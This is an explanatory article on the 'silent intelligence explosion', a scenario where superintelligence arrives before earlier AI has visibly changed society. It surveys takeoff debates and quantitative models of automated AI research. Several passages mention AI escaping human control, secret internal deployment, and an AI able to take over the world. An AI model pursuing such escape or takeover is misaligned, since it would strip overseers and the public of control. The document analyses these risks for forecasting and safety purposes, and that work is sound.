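# The silent intelligence explosion: superintelligence arriving before AI has visibly changed society

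## What the silent intelligence explosion is

The silent intelligence explosion is a possible path for artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough triggers a very rapid rise in its abilities. A society much like today's would then have little warning before it had to deal with AI agents (systems that pursue goals on their own) that far surpass any human and may be outside human control. The name comes from *The first type of transformative AI?*, an article that Forethought, a small research nonprofit, released on 18 December 2025. The article also describes two other paths, in which AI transforms either the economy or the way people reason and decide well before it can match human abilities across the board.

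Lizka Vaintrob wrote the article with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut. Explaining its motivation in a forum post, Vaintrob said that people discussing AI risk often seem to assume that the AI most worth preparing for will emerge into a "normal" world, one that earlier AI has not really transformed. The three do not present the silent path as a forecast. They think that anyone who plans only for the arrival of human-level AI is implicitly betting on something close to this path, and they worry that it gets too much attention because it is easy to picture.

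### AGI, superintelligence and the explosion between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that skilled humans can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. Other writers define these terms differently, which matters when someone announces that AI has reached one of these levels. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, count a system as AGI once it reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their threshold for superintelligence (ASI) is much higher than the usual one. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues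 also point out that AI abilities improve unevenly, so the first system to reach the median human level on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that AI itself drives, so that years of advance take months or less. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, Good wrote, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

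Good's argument does not depend on the society around the machine. It works equally well for a world of automated factories and for the world of 1965, so the claim that the explosion would be silent needs its own support.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides Good's single loop into three: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better computer chips, and AI and robots manufacture more chips. Each loop has a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. "Sudden" in this literature therefore usually means months. The silent path relies heavily on software because a loop that ran through chip production would need robots to do the mining, transport and construction, and such robots would already have visibly changed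 society.

A silent intelligence explosion requires only that AI progress accelerate enough to reach superintelligence before the rest of the world has had time to change. The word "explosion" can suggest something stronger. In some models, the growth rate keeps rising until the curve approaches a vertical line, which is the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models imply, and that progress can be faster than exponential without ever approaching a vertical line.

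### Three paths

On the silent path, AGI arrives in a world "pretty similar to our own", in which the main decision-making institutions have not changed drastically. Forethought does not quantify "modest impacts". *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter edition of Forethought's article, comes closest to giving a benchmark when it notes in a footnote that about a billion people were already using chatbots at least once a week. Forethought still treats that world as untransformed, so heavy use alone cannot rule out the silent path. A more sensible test is whether AI has changed how the economy works, who holds power, or how institutions make decisions. That test leaves many unclear cases, and two people could look at the same year and disagree about whether it was still silent.

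The turbocharged economy begins with AI systems that carry out increasingly ambitious tasks, driving growth across many sectors. People learn by trial and error how to handle autonomous agents of roughly human ability. Fortunes grow while many workers lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field, though it still needs humans, and society has to absorb one new technology after another. An intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a far bigger political issue than it was in 2025, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and very different groups may be in charge.

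Epistemics first (epistemics means how people come to know things) starts less conspicuously, with AI becoming part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate with one another. Forethought compares it to infrastructure, which works in the background and supports other activities, rather than to a tool that a person picks up for a particular job. AI increasingly determines what information people see and what they trust, and more independent systems plug into this infrastructure when they arrive. If it goes well, people who use the right systems understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today, and very large groups may be able to deliberate and make agreements. It can also go badly, with many people relying on assistants that mislead them.

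On the silent path, officials at a finance ministry in the last year before AGI draft memos with a chatbot, and the minister makes decisions much as ministers did in 2025. In the turbocharged economy, the same ministry is trying to replace the income tax once paid by several million people who have lost their jobs, and to work out who is liable when one company's software agent signs a contract with another's. In the epistemics-first scenario, employment may look ordinary, but the ministry, the opposition and the newspapers all consult automated forecasts of what a budget will do, and most of the political fight is over whose forecasts to believe.

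Forethought offers these paths as examples and does not claim that they are exhaustive. Its list of changes that might come early also includes much more centralised control of armed forces, wide access to dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, AI systems that might reasonably count as having moral standing, and working emulations of human brains. In the newsletter edition, Forethought notes that the changes will mostly build up continuously and in parallel, at different speeds, and that treating each as a threshold with a date is a simplification to make their order easier to discuss. Mixtures of these paths are therefore likely. For example, a country with normal growth figures would already be off the silent path if its elections and courts depended on AI judgement.

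### What "silent" means

The word invites at least three readings, and only one of them defines the path: that AI changes society little before the explosion begins.

The term can also mean that the explosion itself is hidden from outsiders. A company might use its best system only for its own work, a practice known as internal deployment, and let that system improve its successors without telling anyone. This could happen on any of the three paths. Even in an economy already disrupted by earlier AI, a laboratory could have a far stronger system that nobody outside has heard of. An explosion could also happen publicly, with weekly announcements and constant press coverage, in a society that had not yet changed much.

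The remaining reading is that daily life changes slowly even after very advanced AI exists. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to this in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that things were so far "much less weird" than it seems they should be. Fortune (June 2025) reported that people argued hotly over the claim on social media. The economist Noah Smith went further in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026, writing that AGI or superintelligence, whichever one calls it, "is certainly here", while people still commute, sit in front of computers and collect their pay. But he gives several reasons why large productivity gains could still come, the most obvious being that building more data centres can multiply the number of AI workers.

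How far this bears on the silent path depends on how superintelligence is defined. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then to one's ten smartest friends, and asking which was smarter. A system could easily win that comparison and still fall well short of the standard Genewein and colleagues use, which is tens of thousands of experts with ten years to work. By that standard, Smith is describing a world that has changed little before superintelligence, as the silent path would lead us to expect.

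Most people who take an intelligence explosion seriously expect large, visible changes to follow it. Forethought says that other transformations may come soon after even a silent one. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, the first people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human deliberation and institutional timetables do not speed up to match, and on the silent path institutions have had no practice with milder changes from AI.

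### Speed and starting point

A silent intelligence explosion is different from a fast takeoff, though the two are easily confused. Takeoff usually means the progression from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast one takes months or less. "Fast" describes only the speed, so a fast takeoff could begin before or after AI has visibly changed society.

In some of Forethought's scenarios, an intelligence explosion happens only after AI has visibly changed society. In the one it calls gradual, better software and chip designs are not enough to make progress accelerate, and acceleration has to wait until AI and robots also run chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and ends with AI doubling in effective scale every few months or faster. By then, mines and factories are automated. In the turbocharged economy scenario, upheaval also comes before the explosion.

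A rapid rise in AI capabilities can also start in an unchanged world and then slow down. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion quickly increases effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) by about three orders of magnitude, then slows. Forethought estimates that this thousandfold gain is worth roughly one jump the size of that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. Whether the burst ended in superintelligence would depend on how close the systems were when it began. If they were not close, society would have some years to adapt to the more capable AI, and the path would no longer be silent.

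### What has to be true

A silent intelligence explosion requires that AI capability rise rapidly to superintelligence and that weaker AI have changed the outside world little by then. Forethought combines these conditions in a belief it calls "rapid AGI", the view that progress is too fast or too sharp for other transformative technologies to be developed and spread. Forethought does not find this belief very compelling, but anyone defending this path has to show that it is true.

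Whether an intelligence explosion is silent depends on two lengths of time. The first is the gap between the first AI that could transform some large part of society and the arrival of superintelligence. The second is the diffusion time, which is how long such AI takes to go from first availability to wide and effective use. The explosion is silent if the gap is shorter. If the gap is two years and diffusion takes ten, offices and ministries will have changed little when superintelligence arrives. If the gap is ten years and diffusion takes two, society will already have been transformed, even if the last step to superintelligence is abrupt.

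The gap could be short for two reasons. A breakthrough might carry AI from systems too weak to transform anything to systems far beyond human ability, with almost no useful stage in between. Or AI might pass through every intermediate stage quickly because AI systems were doing the research. Forethought's one-line description combines the two, with a breakthrough that sets off an explosion, but a series of ordinary improvements could also bring a feedback loop to the point where it accelerates. Diffusion could be slow because of regulation, mistrust, or the work of rebuilding an organisation around a new technology, and its speed will vary by use. Forethought remarks that an automated forecaster could matter a great deal even if only journalists consulted it, much as satellite data improves weather forecasts for people who never look at it. The silent path therefore requires both that the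 average firm adopts AI slowly and that no quicker route to large change succeeds first.

AI that can do the work of AI researchers can probably do much other skilled work too, so employers everywhere would pay for it. For a feedback loop to produce superintelligence before AI has visibly changed society, either AI research must be unusually easy to automate, or the loop must run so fast that employers have no time to adopt the AI.

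Secrecy would make a silent intelligence explosion more likely by delaying the spread of the most capable AI, since other firms cannot adopt a system that its developer keeps to itself. But secrecy is not necessary, because a company that sold every model on the day it finished training could still bring about a silent explosion if each model became obsolete before customers had worked out how to use it.

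## How a sudden breakthrough could bring superintelligence into an unchanged world

A breakthrough could set off a silent intelligence explosion if a single missing idea separates today's AI from machines that think as flexibly as people do.

### Fast takeoff and the missing insight

The standard terms for this scenario come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. He warned that in a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to do anything.

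Bostrom also offered a rough formula for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can speed up because effort surges, for instance when AI starts doing the research itself, or because recalcitrance drops sharply. Bostrom illustrated such a drop with an imagined project that has everything it needs except one insight. The machine stays below human level until somebody supplies that insight. It may then go straight to far above human level, because it already has speed, memory and stored knowledge that it can now use effectively.

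Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had defended the idea of a sudden takeoff for years, most prominently in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought one small project could build an AI that improved itself until it outclassed the rest of the world. Hanson replied that intelligence is mostly a large collection of specific skills and knowledge. Because many groups build and trade these, he thought no single team was likely to get far ahead of the others. He also thought AI would earn money at every stage of its development, which would give it plenty of time to change the economy.

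In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains by using its abilities to make itself smarter. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection made a fairly small number of changes to an ape brain, and the resulting animal built nuclear reactors, which nothing in its ancestral environment had required. Yudkowsky later gave a rough estimate that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. An AI project might likewise have nearly all the right components and produce nothing important until it added the last one.

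He also compared AI to a nuclear pile, where a tiny improvement in the design can make an enormous difference to the outcome. If each round of fission produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times it grows until something stops it.

### Byrnes's "brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes gives the fullest modern version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where "foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, knows that his is now a minority view. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect a smooth path to superintelligence from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots.

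Byrnes thinks that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, however much their developers scale or refine them. He says they can't, for example, write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects that a different learning method will, one that works like the human cortex. The cortex contains about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar design, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a rather small genome. With that one design, people learned to farm, do science and fly rockets. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, and he thinks nobody has found it yet because neuroscientists still disagree about what the units do.

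Several commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that there is such a secret left to find. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. The same commenter pointed out that several rival designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the standard LLM design. That could mean that most of the gains come from scale or, as another commenter replied, that all these designs share the same limitation.

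Byrnes thinks a much better method could exist without anyone having found it, even with so much money at stake. He concedes that this kind of oversight is rare, but offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unproved when he wrote, to argue that a problem that has resisted everyone for a very long time could still have a simple solution. He does not expect LLMs to find the new method by themselves, because he thinks they will remain research aids comparable to a search engine or a programming editor.

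Byrnes's next premise is a guess that running an AI of human level and speed, or even training it from scratch, would take about one consumer gaming processor. Training would then use a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as much, and estimated that this cost about $200,000 in 2025. A small company could afford even the higher figure. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

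The amount of research matters even more to Byrnes's argument. He thinks it might take between zero and 30 person-years to get from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to a superintelligence. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs.

Byrnes expects such a small number because the two kinds of system learn differently. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no obvious way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. By the time it could use language well and do intellectual work that LLMs cannot, it would already have overcome every obstacle that he can think of. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work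 to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far above any human. Developers could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes therefore expects at most two years between "seemingly irrelevant" AI and superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points in the same week. He expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks. He thinks cautious developers could lengthen the transition by months but not by years.

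### Where the silence comes from

The intelligence explosion could be silent if little research separates an unimpressive system from a superhuman one. During the last two years before superintelligence, perhaps until the final few weeks, the new kind of AI would then be worse than an LLM at nearly everything people would pay for. Without a product to sell, it would have no customers whose lives it could change. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of computer science that has some enthusiasts and a few niche uses but that most people ignore.

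Cheap computation reinforces this. A company that needs billions of dollars for data centres has to show investors some revenue, which pushes it to release what it has. A team with ten good processors doesn't have that pressure, and its engineers will get more done by improving the current version than by preparing it for customers. Byrnes doubts that even the developers will make much practical use of the system before it becomes superintelligent.

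This scenario does not require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to speed it up greatly, it will be good at everything else too, and will already have crossed the dangerous threshold. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) is low over the whole range that matters, so ordinary human effort is enough to reach superintelligence.

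Besides a quiet laboratory, the silent path requires that all the other AI in use at the time has left society largely unchanged, and nothing about the cortex guarantees that. Byrnes relies on his low opinion of LLMs for this second condition. He expects them to become better, cheaper and far more widespread, and people to take them for granted as they do mobile phones. If LLMs instead replace a large share of office work, a superintelligence from a basement will arrive in a world already in upheaval.

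In 2025 he guessed that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away. LLMs would have little time to spread before a breakthrough in 2030, but a generation before one in 2050. The case for a silent intelligence explosion gets weaker the longer the breakthrough takes, unless LLMs stop improving well before they transform society.

### Would a weaker version come first?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes that the gap would be short, arguing that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a poor version that developers can combine with LLMs and use for whatever it does well. Even a method with a simple core can take a long time to develop, as modern LLMs did, though a 30-page guide could explain their core. The commenter also questions the claim that brain-like AI must learn without imitation. Human brains may not imitate text as LLMs do, but engineers could still train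 a brain-like system heavily by imitation to make it useful sooner.

The reply also examines the comparison with board games. Chess and Go programs both took many years to move through the range of human ability. For self-taught programs, the reply estimates that a tenfold increase in computation raises ability by about two to four standard deviations among human players. Going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, the reply expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top human experts, so the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

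Whether such a factor slows progress depends on how much hardware the first working system needs. If it needs ten processors, its developers could rent 300 times as many within days, and Byrnes's scenario is still possible. If it needs a large data centre, getting 300 times as much hardware would take years of building. According to the reply, the new method will probably be very inefficient at first and work only at enormous scale, so someone will have automated large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. A well-funded laboratory with a partly working system would have strong reason to use it.

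Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff requires a specific bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but holds it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. He also expects that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them with the details. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long run of efficiency improvements in LLMs reflects their dependence on data and computing power, so brain-like AI need not follow the same pattern. The bottleneck proposed in the reply is efficiency. A system might start out a thousand times less efficient than a brain and take years to catch up. Neither side has an example of brain-like AI, but the reply at least describes how new methods usually develop.

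### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano made a more general form of this objection seven years earlier, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on an AI that merely transformed the economy, and made extraordinary profits for those six months. Superintelligence could arrive in an unchanged world only if everyone missed or turned down that opportunity.

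Christiano also answered the argument from evolution. Natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for being useful, so we can infer little from their uselessness about how useful engineers can make a nearly human AI. AI developers will try to make it useful from the beginning, and will give up other things, such as speed or low cost, to get general ability early. I think this difference is the weak point of Yudkowsky's analogy.

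Evolution shows that a small design change can have a huge effect, but it shows this only for a process that was not aimed at finding profitable intermediate stages.

*Takeoff speeds* makes the disagreement testable by defining a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At growth of 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano claims that the economy will spend several years at intermediate growth rates.

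"Slow" is a confusing name for a gradual takeoff, because AI that earns money early also funds faster research. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, since the distinction is about how abrupt the change is rather than how soon it comes.

The test can also mislead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that a steadily growing AI sector barely affects total output until it is a large part of the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output and grows fourfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. After three years, output has gone from 100 to about 172. A year later it is about 367, more than double. In the four years before that jump, output rose by less than 80 per cent, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

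In that imaginary world, AI already produces more than a third of all output just before the jump, so the intelligence explosion is not silent. A smooth takeoff by Christiano's test rules out a silent explosion, but a sharp takeoff could still come after AI has visibly changed society.

AI Impacts looked for past accelerations that would have failed the same test, scaled to the slower growth of earlier times. It found two in one long series of estimates of world output, both from around the agricultural revolution. Christiano had believed there were none. He accepted the correction, but suspected that better data would make the two accelerations look less abrupt. Estimates of output that far back depend heavily on guesses about population.

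### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted in 2021

In September 2021 the two men debated this in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its trend until AI killed everyone. He gave two reasons. First, the decisive AI might be an odd prototype outside the main line of investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was. Second, regulation would stop weaker AI from doing much for the economy. For example, a vaccine that AI designed in an hour would still take years to be approved.

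Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries, with investment rising into the trillions of dollars. He thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, might quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

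Five years later, world output is still growing at a few per cent a year. Yudkowsky expected this, but so did Christiano for any year before the acceleration begins, so the growth figures do not yet favour either view. Coding tools are better evidence. Christiano roughly projected that they would earn at most about $320 million a year by 2026, and companies now earn billions from them. He was right that a weak early product would improve through many saleable versions, but he greatly underestimated the pace. He also expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, but it became the most valuable company in the world.

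Yudkowsky's predictions are harder to score because he allowed for so many outcomes. Christiano complained at the time that Yudkowsky kept describing events such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as victories for his view without saying in advance what that view ruled out. Yudkowsky replied that his model's firmest predictions were about what happens after AI passes the critical threshold. That may be true, but it means years of gradual, profitable progress can count only weakly against him.

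Christiano was not certain either. In a later discussion, he gave about a 30 per cent chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

### How often technologies jump

Forethought argues that the silent path is unlikely, partly because large discontinuities in technological progress have historically been rare. It therefore expects AI systems that fall short of AGI to be capable enough to cause a lot of change.

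The main evidence on sudden breakthroughs is the *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which AI Impacts completed in 2020. The researchers collected suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly and assembled data on nearly forty trends. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly represented more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, and about half contained a jump of some size.

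Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a sudden breakthrough. Chemists had spent centuries making explosives modestly more powerful for their weight. Pound for pound, the first atomic bombs were thousands of times more powerful, a gain that would have taken roughly seven thousand years at the earlier rate. This greatly increased the explosive power an aircraft could carry in 1945. But the first bombs were so expensive that the investigation found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, and a comparable gain on that measure required costs to fall.

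One third is probably too high for technology in general, because people suggested these cases for their apparent abruptness. Many of the jumps were also in a single feature, whereas Christiano's argument is about usefulness, which a great many people are paying to improve. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially as a passenger liner, so its record size is weak evidence about jumps in usefulness.

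The choice of measure can also change how large a jump looks afterwards. During the 2021 exchange, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of the earlier trend. After rechecking the ratings, he raised this to seven to nine years, then settled on ten. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find some scale on which a surprise looks predictable in hindsight. Part of the jump also came from DeepMind putting much more money and hardware into Go than anyone had before.

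The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Christiano accepted that big jumps happen in areas where few people are working, as in Go before DeepMind. But he denied that an area that could produce something as valuable as AGI would stay neglected for long, because investors would notice it before it overtook existing methods. The base rate can't resolve this disagreement, since the answer depends on how broadly one defines the field. AI as a whole is one of the most crowded fields in the world, but research on brain-like learning methods, where Byrnes expects the breakthrough, is much less crowded.

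A hundred-year threshold is also a poor guide for a technology that improves as quickly as AI. Christiano cited an OpenAI measurement in which the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition halved in a little over a year. At that pace, the thousandfold reduction that Byrnes predicts would take about ten halvings, or somewhat more than a decade. The full jump would be larger, because Byrnes expects the more efficient system to do things that no LLM can. Still, the reduction in computation alone would fall far short of a hundred years of progress, and it would let a small company afford to train such a system.

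## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress on its own

AI could also reach superintelligence quickly without a major new idea, if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Each improvement could be as ordinary as the ones human researchers already make every month. Progress would still speed up, because each improvement would enlarge the workforce looking for the next one.

### Once round the loop

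A company whose AI could do everything its researchers and engineers do could run many copies of it on the chips it already has. The copies would test new training methods, speed up slow code and write practice problems for the next model. Some of their improvements would cut the computation each copy needs, so the same chips could run more copies. Others would let the company train a more capable system without buying more chips, and copies of that system would do better research. Either kind of improvement would give the company a stronger AI workforce for the next round of research.

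*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also assumes that all the chips now used to serve customers would go to research, so a company that did this would have to stop serving customers.

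The software loop would be the hardest of the three loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* to notice from outside. Suppliers, workers and local governments would see new chip factories being built, but a software loop uses buildings, chips and electricity that the company already has, and it produces better software that the company can use almost at once. The silent path therefore depends heavily on whether software alone can keep progress accelerating.

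### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is effective research labour, and the left side is how fast software improves. Lambda (λ) describes how much adding researchers helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a team of fixed size can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

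Once AI does all the research, the supply of researchers depends on the software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ − β). This rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r, the returns to research effort, is greater than 1, where r = λ/β. If r is below 1, growth slows down. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate.

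For their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They set the first at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. During the ninth doubling, the growth rate passes ten times its starting level, at which point a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The nine doublings together take about 17 months.

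If the pattern continued forever, all the remaining doublings would take less than two more months, and A would become infinite about 19 months after the start. Nobody expects that to happen, because physical limits would eventually push r below 1. The model is useful only for the period before then.

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, each takes 23 per cent longer, and the same nine doublings take about nine years. Software still gets roughly 500 times better, but other people have far longer to respond.

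### How well anyone knows r

The values in the example come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with growth in the number of people publishing on them. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down after full automation. The estimates make acceleration more likely than not, but they are much too imprecise to show whether it would happen.

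The estimates could also be wrong in ways that the intervals do not capture. AI developers used far more computation every year over the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Some software ideas, such as the transformer, bring large gains in big training runs but only small gains in little ones. In a software loop the supply of chips hardly grows, so r would be lower than the historical record suggests. On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains from further training or better tools after the main training run, and including these could raise r. Counting authors is a crude measure of research effort and could bias the result either way.

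The λ of 1.40 is odd because, taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models assume that λ is at most 1, as does *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), because researchers duplicate each other's work and need time to coordinate. Data from periods of steady growth give a much better estimate of the ratio of λ to β, r, than of either number, so a reasonable test is to lower λ to 1 while keeping r at about 1.4. Beta then has to be about 0.72. Progress still accelerates, but it takes around 23 months to become ten times as fast, six months longer than with a λ of 1.40.

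A more serious problem is that no field has ever had as many researchers as automation would provide. The worked example begins at today's pace and leaves out any immediate gain from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI systems. If the equation held at that scale, a thousandfold increase in labour with λ at 1.40 would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast overnight, which is absurd. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. The standard models assume that this never gets harder, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI finds that assumption implausible, but still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

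Adding more AI researchers may also be a poor substitute for having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. The paper therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computation on those tasks. If the students could never replace Radford, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher would help less than the model suggests, and making the AI more capable would help more. Estimates of r combine both kinds of improvement in a single number, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

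### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which use computation. If a company had a million times more ideas but no additional chips to test them on, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. How much this matters depends on how far careful thinking can make up for fewer experiments per idea.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond by using far more computation per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. If the mix hardly changes, each is of little use without the other. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but when σ is 0, more thinking adds nothing unless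 the number of experiments rises in proportion.

Their first model gave σ = 2.58. In that case chips do not block the loop, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as before. In their second model, they assume that useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, so they count how many nearly full-sized training runs a company could afford. This gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

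So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, even the first model's estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. They also had no figures for how much computation most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year. A constant error in the assumed ratio of research to training computation would not matter, but if the true ratio changed much over the decade, the second model could be badly wrong.

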